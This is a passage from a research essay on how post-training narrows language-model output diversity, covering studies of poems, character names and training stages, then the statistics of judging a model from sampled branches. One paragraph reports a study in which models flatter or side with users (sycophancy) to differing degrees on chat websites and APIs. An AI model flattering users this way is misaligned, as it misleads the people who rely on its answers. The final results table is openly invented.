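Longer texts show the same mixture of stock choices and rare ones. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.13 million poems with 16 open-weight post-trained models, across 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models opened 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, so a large enough batch includes unusual choices. The most common 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of occurrences, compared with 25% in 1,442 published poems. Some of that gap is due to the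 larger size of the generated collections, because a larger collection contains more rare words, so 1% of its vocabulary covers more words.

Character names are even more concentrated. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With no countermeasure, an average of more than a fifth of a model's named characters shared its most common name, and Elara and Elias recurred across models and languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register. Neither this study nor the poetry study compares models with their own base versions, so neither shows whether post-training caused the concentration.

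### The dispute over training stages

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by a preference stage that uses DPO or RLHF, and often by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Some researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the preference stage. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Text-davinci-002 and the OLMo conversations are evidence against this explanation, since OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised methods alone and the OLMo conversations looped most after supervised fine-tuning.

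*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same three stages with different data. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources. The researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the replies' embeddings. Separately, Parikh gave the one-word requests to three open models after each stage. Changes below are percentages of the base model's value.

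| Model and measure | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think, embedding distance | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, embedding distance | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers | −58 | −6 | −2 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B, entropy of one-word answers | −38 | −13 | −2 | 47 |
| Tülu 3 8B, entropy of one-word answers | −25 | −1 | +3 | 77 |

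Supervised fine-tuning causes the largest loss of diversity in every row, while the loss from DPO depends on how much diversity remains before it. Think had little left when it reached DPO, whereas Instruct had more and lost 23 points. Supervised fine-tuning can also restore diversity: Instruct began that stage with 38% of the base model's diversity and ended it with 62%.

This makes sense if supervised fine-tuning mostly copies the variety of its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that the method has no built-in bias towards collapse, and that with enough examples a model's diversity approaches that of the examples' source. Two teacher models are a narrow source, and the top-rated outputs behind text-davinci-002 may have been one too.

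The OLMo conversations fit less well, because they became much more varied after the DPO stage, where Karouzos and colleagues found no recovery on average. But their measure compares separate replies, while looping happens within one text, so a model that got stuck in a different loop each time could still score as diverse.

Other models don't all follow the pattern in the table. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B by 42% and DPO lowered it by 21%, compared with 15% and 26% for the 13B model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured OLMo-2 7B with a different method and found a drop at every stage. In a separate open pipeline, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. It therefore seems wrong to attribute the drop to one stage in general. How much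 each stage contributes in commercial models is unknown because their makers don't publish the intermediate checkpoints.

The measurements also have problems. Karouzos and colleagues took all their samples at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so they may well have understated the loss of diversity. Think and Instruct have different starting points, and their data differ in more than the number of sources, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that number. In Parikh's test, the base models continued raw text, so part of the first drop in diversity comes from the model learning to answer the question.

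To get around this, Parikh read the base models' probabilities for the most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share. Fine-tuning mostly concentrated the models' output on answers they already ranked highly. "Serendipity" is an exception, because the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 valid answers, while the supervised version gave it 14% of the time. Later training reduced this to 2%.

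### Proposed causes

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This is the most direct evidence about a cause, but it concerns only one plot.

A more general proposal is that people who rate replies prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and describes it as a fault in the data, so any method that learns from ratings would pick it up. The poetry contests fit this proposal, since raters' preferences tracked how pleasant the poems were, not how original. Averaging ratings may narrow output further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of replies, and the judges often disagreed. Reward models matched human ratings less well on replies that divided people, so training on the models'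 scores could push a language model towards one taste where readers have several. But typicality bias can't explain narrowing in supervised fine-tuning unless ratings were also used to choose the training examples.

Christiano had argued that a reward which judges each reply alone gives a model no reason to vary its answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains why variety then disappears instead of just going unrewarded. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B a tenth of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.6. In a simple policy-gradient update, the expected push on each option is its probability times the difference between its score and the average:

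A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20

B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04

Both methods are correct, but training strengthens A five times as much as B, so A's lead grows. Once B is rare, it is seldom sampled and gets almost no reinforcement, so its decline is hard to reverse.

Post-training does not always reduce diversity much. Reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity in the Think model, and OLMo models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept an average of 93% of its diversity. However, those OLMo models solved only 50% to 61% of primary-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so the training may have changed them less.

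Chat formatting may also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite research that attributes a loss of diversity to chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. This would fit the effect of assistant-style openings in Yang and colleagues' experiment and janus's finding that text-davinci-002 gave a flatter spread of numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session. But formatting can't fully explain the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, accuracy on checkable tasks fell by 8% to 32%, while diversity stayed as low as before.

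Whatever the cause, sampling settings can't easily repair the resulting distribution. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and call this a failure of calibration, which takes two forms. In the first, the model ranks good next tokens among bad ones, so any cut-off either excludes some good tokens or lets in bad ones. In the second, the model ranks the good tokens at the top, but their probabilities fall too steeply.

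When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is asked to name a random US state, its lack of diversity comes only from the steepness of its output distribution. The researchers applied a cut-off that kept as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones, without using information about which tokens were valid. With a suitable temperature, this produced an even spread of states and no errors, so the valid tokens must have ranked above the invalid ones. The same cut-off worked less well for random digits, where the ranking was also faulty.

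They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if almost all output has to be valid, adjusting temperature alone can preserve at most about half the possible diversity at each step with a real choice, so ten such steps would preserve no more than about a thousandth. This is a convincing description of the probabilities, and it explains why a higher temperature did so little for text-davinci-002, but it doesn't identify what in the training made the probabilities so steep.

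*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts that called for an even choice. The gap in scores between options was sometimes more than 14, giving odds of over a million to one at temperature 1 and about 1,100 to one at temperature 2.

### What prompting and training recover

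Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which allows a higher temperature by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. At a temperature of 2, similarity was still above 0.8 for 61% of pairs of replies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got closer to the limit of what filtering can do by allowing only tokens they had already labelled as valid for the first two steps of a reply. This raised average embedding distance from 0.25 to 0.40, while the best ordinary cut-off reached 0.33. The distribution therefore contains the alternatives, but finding them required a second model to judge where each token led.

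Asking for several answers in one reply produces more variety than asking for one answer at a time. In verbalized sampling, the user requests, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. The model can avoid repeating itself because its earlier answers are in its context, which isn't the case across separate replies. For the same reason, the models West and Potts tested spread their numbers more evenly in lists of ten.

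Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of this on names. The model first wrote a story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Normally, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. Choosing among the five sets cut that rate by 89%, and also rejecting names that had become common reduced it to 0.4%. When the model used placeholders but wasn't asked for alternatives, it still mostly chose its usual names, so the improvement seems to have come from proposing several candidates. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary story, and the researchers don't claim that the plots became more varied.

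Forbidding the usual answers helped less. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, Gemma began using Hemlock, and the share of English names that appear in a US register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no measurable benefit. Parikh saw something similar when an earlier panel of 44 models was asked to name an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian.

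Several groups have changed the models themselves. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B under numbered roles ("You are role 3") and rewarded each role for answers unlike those of the others, if they passed a quality threshold. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10 percentage points. However, much of the variety comes from sending a different role with each request. The model is designed to return to its standard behaviour without a role, so ten branches from an ordinary prompt might be only about as varied as before training.

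In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) made the replies of six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, less alike on three creativity tests without retraining the models. They scaled up weights that mattered for prompts like "Surprise me" but not for ones like "Be precise". Human raters found the modified models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original and surprising, but less useful.

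### When a single answer is wanted

When a question has only one right answer, post-training is meant to narrow the distribution. On primary-school maths, OLMo's base model was right 56% of the time with one attempt, and the Think model was right 93% of the time. Taking a majority vote over 16 replies raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for the base model and 0.4 for Think, whose replies nearly all gave the same correct answer.

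To find out how much of the lost diversity consisted of errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct replies only. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the lost diversity had come from wrong answers. On a second programming set, 38% remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for instructions about format, where the correct replies had themselves become more alike. This matters to someone who samples many attempts in the hope of finding a new approach, though not to someone who needs only one solution.

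Agreement among replies also doesn't help when the shared answer is false. Majority voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the replies agreed on the misconception.

Stories are harder to judge. On writing prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the post-trained ones, yet a language-model judge preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. The post-trained stories also used a more varied vocabulary, even though their content was more alike. A reader who wants one good story is better off with the post-trained model. However, the judge compared stories two at a time, so its preferences don't reflect how similar a model's stories were to one another.

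Removing errors explains none of the narrowing in random numbers or one-word answers, because every integer from 0 to 10 was a valid reply and "elm" was as correct as "oak."

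## What a set of observed branches can establish about a model

Suppose someone posts five branches of a story, all of which end with the narrator walking out, and concludes that the model ends such stories this way. The step from the five branches to the model's output distribution rests on five premises:

1. The branches are fair draws, meaning that only the model's probabilities decided which texts appear.
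2. There are enough branches.
3. The observer knows the sampling settings and the whole input, including any text the interface added.
4. The prompt is typical of the prompts that the conclusion covers.
5. The observer decided what would count as a match before reading the branches.

When a premise fails, a narrower conclusion often survives. Five branches from an odd prompt, for example, are still evidence about that prompt.

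### Draws, settings, prompts and categories

A tree can look like a set of random draws without being one. In *-generAItor*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2024) argue that chat interfaces leave out uncertainty and alternatives, so they present a tree editor. Their tree comes from beam search, which repeatedly extends a limited set of candidate texts and keeps the most probable ones. The tree is useful for comparing the most likely continuations of two prompts that differ only in, say, a person's name. But it can leave out thousands of less likely texts that together hold most of the probability.

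Some API settings also select among texts before anyone sees them. For *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, the writer published full prompts and completions from an experiment with text-davinci-002. The statistician Andrew Gelman had suggested this as a way to separate the writer's contributions from the model's. The published settings include "Best of: 18", which made OpenAI's API generate 18 completions and return only the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The writer had also set two penalties to 0.95, which made the model less likely to reuse words. Readers could not have inferred these settings from the completions alone.

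On a chat website, the observer usually can't see the settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that the same models flatter or side with the user to different degrees on chat websites and through APIs. Because the researchers couldn't control the websites' settings, they sent each prompt three times. All three replies received the same label in 75.8% of 12,000 combinations of model, prompt and type of sycophancy. The researchers then set the API temperature to 0 for three of the models, and their conclusions about significance stayed the same in all 12 comparisons. Temperature therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between websites and APIs, but hidden instructions might. An observer who has used only the website should limit the conclusion to the website.

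The prompt is often unrepresentative because the observer kept it for its striking results. Suppose half of a model's replies to any prompt have some feature. Five branches will all have it about 3% of the time, but a person who samples five branches from each of thirty prompts has a 61% chance of seeing this at least once.

Choosing the category after reading the branches has a similar effect. Suppose stories vary independently in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it rains or whether the narrator has a name, and each feature is present half the time. Five stories will all match on at least one feature in 48% of cases. A reader who notices that it rains in all five may have found a tendency of the model or just a feature that happened to match. Five new branches would usually show which.

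### How many branches are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate | Seen in 1 reply | Seen in 5 | Seen in 10 | Seen in 20 | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
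| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

At a rate of 5%, even ten branches will miss the behaviour more often than not.

The same arithmetic limits what unanimous branches show. If the true rate were 55%, all five of five branches would still match about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So five out of five supports only the claim that the rate is above about 55%, at 95% one-sided confidence. Ten out of ten raises this lower bound to 74%, and twenty out of twenty raises it to 86%. To claim at the same confidence that a model does something at least 95% of the time, an observer needs 59 matches in a row. Likewise, if none of twenty branches shows a behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 14%.

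Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more branches than detecting that it occurs. If ten of twenty branches end with the narrator leaving, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 27% to 73%. If fifty of a hundred do, it runs from 40% to 60%.

Comparing two models is even harder. If both models had a true exit rate of 70%, a gap at least as wide as five exits out of five from one and two out of five from the other would still appear about 8% of the time.

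How much a single reply leaves out also depends on the model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models judged persuasive arguments in three separate runs. For seven of them, any two runs agreed on at least 86% of the judgments. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 58.5% of the time. Experience with a consistent model is therefore a poor guide to how many samples another model needs.

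### Branches that share an opening

The formulas above assume independent draws from the original prompt. Branches in a tree usually share text beyond the prompt, so anything already determined by that text is the same in every branch that shares it.

In an extreme case, an observer samples one opening paragraph and draws twenty endings from it. Stories from the prompt are equally likely to end happily or sadly, but the opening paragraph determines which, so all twenty endings agree. Twenty independently sampled stories would all agree about once in 524,000 attempts. The observer has twenty samples of what follows that paragraph, but only one of what follows the prompt.

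Usually the opening settles the outcome only in part. Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their correction works here. If the tree has k independently sampled openings with m endings each, the effective number of independent replies is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between openings. At ρ = 0 every ending counts in full, and at ρ = 1 only the k openings count.

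In the example of the character who may leave home, 10% of the replies that begin with "Well" advise leaving, compared with 90% of the rest. The variance between the two kinds of opening is 0.12 and the total variance is 0.21, so ρ is 0.57. If an observer samples four first words and draws five endings from each, the twenty replies give an estimate only about as precise as six independent replies would. The standard error of the estimated share that advise leaving is 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for twenty independent replies.

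To learn what a model does with a prompt, it is usually better to start from the root each time, even though reusing an opening saves tokens. The exception is a search for forking tokens, which needs the shared text.

### How much selection a curated path contains

In a curated tree, the user has also chosen the text that the branches share. If the user always continues the saddest branch, the new samples will soon be continuations of a very sad text, and the model's output will seem gloomy in general.

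The number of options roughly measures how much the user contributed. Choosing one of five branches at each of six levels selects one of 5⁶ = 15,625 paths, which is about 14 bits (log₂ 15,625 ≈ 13.9). The selection feels smaller because the user has read only thirty passages. Suppose half of the continuations at every level are gloomy. Without selection, the model writes six gloomy passages in a row once in 64 attempts. A user who picks a gloomy branch whenever at least one of the five is gloomy gets six in a row 83% of the time.

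The effect of selection also has an upper limit. Picking one of five samples can make a given continuation at most five times as likely to survive, so six levels can multiply the probability of a finished text by at most 15,625. If a user can get a certain kind of ending almost every time with that much selection, the model must produce it unaided at least about once in 15,625 attempts. A curated path supports this weak claim about a rate, provided that the user never backtracked and never typed anything, since a typed word could have had an arbitrarily low probability.

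Few published texts come with the numbers needed for this calculation. code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *language ex machina* from a heading and a single punctuation mark, "with curation on Loom" and occasional small edits. That description is honest, but it omits how many branches the curator rejected at each step. janus has described drawing fewer than five completions on average at a branch point, and sometimes more than a hundred, with the next branch point usually no more than a paragraph away. janus's largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest path was about 300 pages, or 3% of the tree.

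A good curated branch also doesn't show that other people could get the same result. *What’s Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes what a model can produce from what users can steer it to produce. In user studies of image generators and language models, all the models could produce high-quality outputs but performed poorly when users tried to steer them. An experienced Loom user's best tree may therefore reflect the user's skill as much as the model's abilities.

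### Whether readers supply the meaning

A sceptical reader of janus's essay on language models as "multiverse generators" raised a different objection. The reader found the idea natural and useful, but suspected that it was compelling mostly because people are so good at reading meaning into text. Many other systems branch too. A chess engine such as Stockfish assigns a value to each legal move, and a simple formula could turn those values into probabilities and the game into an enormous tree. Replacing "language model" with "Stockfish" would leave the essay about as accurate but much less moving. Reynolds and McDonell partly concede the point, since they also apply their framework to human imagination.

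Some evidence suggests that people's expectations affect what they see in a model. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video led viewers to credit the models with more developed cognitive and emotional capacities, although the models were the same. Someone who opens Loom expecting to meet a character may be similarly influenced.

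The objection is strong against the analogy and against the feeling of depth that a large tree can give, but it is much weaker against a count. If 19 of 20 stories end at a wedding, that figure doesn't depend on how moved anyone was, and we could count the endings of chess games in the same way.

A review of the mode collapse essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, gives the best case for open-ended observation. The reviewer valued the case study for giving people a phrase for the phenomenon and for being an example of a rare kind of research, in which researchers watch what models do over long stretches of text and draw their questions from what they see. The reviewer thought its exact details mattered little. Most published work starts from a question chosen beforehand. The reviewer argued that it helps to look before deciding what to ask, because models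 behave in so many ways.

The later history mostly supports this. Reading branches was a good way to find the question. No benchmark in 2022 tested whether a story would keep ending early or whether a model chose one number unusually often, and researchers have since built many tests of both kinds of sameness. Reading branches was less successful at finding the cause, which the same essay wrongly identified as a particular training method. The first attempt to repeat the essay's results also led to a dispute about which of them held up.

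### How people judge a model from one output or several

For *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended work. These researchers often sampled five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for a prompt, found longer lists overwhelming, and had no agreed way to describe how varied a set of texts was. One wondered whether stories with different plots were really different if they all had a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Before she had API access, she had enlisted her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour.

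Evidence is mixed on whether seeing several replies makes people trust a model more appropriately. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one GPT-4 reply to a question and, in other conditions, ten replies. The number of replies had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, but it did not find that. With only 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

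The interviews are more informative. Several people took agreement between replies as a sign of accuracy, and one said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, they wouldn't even check Google. People interpreted disagreement in different ways. On a logic puzzle, it convinced one person that the model had no idea what it was talking about. On other questions, one person took the variety as a sign of wide knowledge, and another found it more human.

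As with TruthfulQA, replies to the puzzle can agree on a wrong answer. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother. Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The question is which of them has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. In one published set of ten replies, seven began by naming Keira and only two began with Clarissa.

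A larger experiment did find effects. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension. Comprehension improved with two passages, but not significantly with three.

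Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from the AI's and who then read a single passage, or several that agreed, 54 switched to the AI's answer. They included 18 of the 19 who had been right and then read only wrong passages. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 people ended up with the majority answer. A single passage moved 14 of 15 people, so agreement between passages could hardly increase that rate. These figures probably overstate how far people believed the AI, because the question was part of a reading test and some may have just reported what they had read.

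Better displays of outputs help with some judgments and hinder others. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges the words different outputs share, so that each output becomes a path through one graph. They compared it with a plain list in three online studies.

| Task | People analysed | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 points (3 to 21) |
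| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 points (2 to 10) |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points (4 to 16) |

People can therefore misjudge even a complete and unpruned set of branches, depending on how it is displayed. Two details weaken the results. The analysis of the single-set study left out 18 of the 44 participants because they had not completed the task with both displays. The diversity study treated the set sampled at the higher temperature as the correct answer, though the temperatures differed by only 0.1. Even a much larger difference can have no effect on the output. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god, it answered Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

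### From an observation to a test

janus's story about the chatbot's lawyer makes a good example, because the narrator's early exits were striking but also turned up in the base model davinci. OpenAI has withdrawn both of the original models, but anyone with a suitable computer can still test the general question: does post-training make narrators walk out of stories? OLMo 3 7B would suit the purpose, since both its base version and its post-trained versions are free to download. The results below are invented.

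Before sampling, the researcher writes down a claim and a coding rule. The claim is "When a story opens with a dispute at work, the narrator leaves within 300 tokens more often in the post-trained model's continuations than in the base model's." Under the coding rule, walking out, resigning and hanging up the phone all count as leaving, unless the narrator comes back before the text ends.

One prompt can't support a claim about stories in general, so the researcher writes forty openings that vary in setting, style and hostility, and doesn't change them afterwards. The researcher leaves out the lawyer's story because the claim came from it, so it can't be an independent test.

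Forty openings with five stories each and ten openings with twenty stories each both give 200 stories per model, but stories from the same opening resemble one another. If the correlation ρ between stories from the same opening is 0.3, the forty openings are equivalent to about 91 independent stories and the ten openings to only about 30.

The base model continues each opening as plain text. The post-trained model does the same, and also receives each opening as a chat request to continue the story. Without the post-trained model's plain-text condition, the researcher couldn't tell an effect of post-training from an effect of chat formatting. The researcher specifies in advance that the main comparison is between the base model and the post-trained model in chat, since people use the model through chat.

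All three conditions use temperature 1 with no top-p or top-k truncation, no repetition penalties and no best-of selection. The log records these settings along with the exact model files, software version, random seeds, system prompt and length limit.

The researcher fixes the number of stories in advance and keeps every one. Refusals and gibberish count as stories without an exit, and the researcher reports how many of them there were. Dropping them could by itself create a difference, because a base model at temperature 1 is more likely to start writing a different document.

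Before coding, a program removes chat remarks such as "Here's the continuation", shuffles the 600 stories and hides their origin. Two people then apply the coding rule separately. The blinding will be imperfect, since practised readers often recognise a chat model's style, but it is better than letting the person who proposed the claim label the stories knowing which model wrote them. The rule also has to cover awkward cases, such as replies whose conclusion differs from their opening. Of the GPT-4 replies that began by naming Keira, one concluded that the answer was Clarissa and another that nobody had an elder brother, so a coder who read only the first sentence would have recorded both wrongly.

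A language model could do the coding more cheaply, if the researcher tests it first. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) describes such a test, in which two Claude models each scored 89 passages five times. Sonnet 5's scores varied less than Opus 5's, but only because it gave nearly every passage a zero for one of the qualities. The paper notes that "repeatability is not validity," and also compares the scores with those of another company's model and of human readers. Here, the two human coders could label a hundred stories, and the researcher would check that the model agreed with them equally well on stories from each condition.

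For each opening, the researcher subtracts the base model's share of exits from the post-trained model's, then averages the forty differences. The spread of those differences determines the interval around the average. Treating each opening as one observation avoids counting five similar stories as five independent results.

| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
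| Stories with an exit | 48 of 200 | 66 of 200 | 92 of 200 |
| Share | 24% | 33% | 46% |
| Difference from base (95% interval) | | 9 points (−1 to 19) | 22 points (11 to 33) |

With these results, the claim holds for the model as people use it. It would be false to say that the narrator nearly always leaves, since more than half of the chat stories have no exit. A quarter of the base model's stories have an exit even without post-training. The cause of the difference would remain uncertain, because the plain-text interval includes zero and chat formatting may account for much of the difference. The researcher could next run the same forty openings on OLMo's intermediate checkpoints to see whether exits become more common at a particular stage of training.
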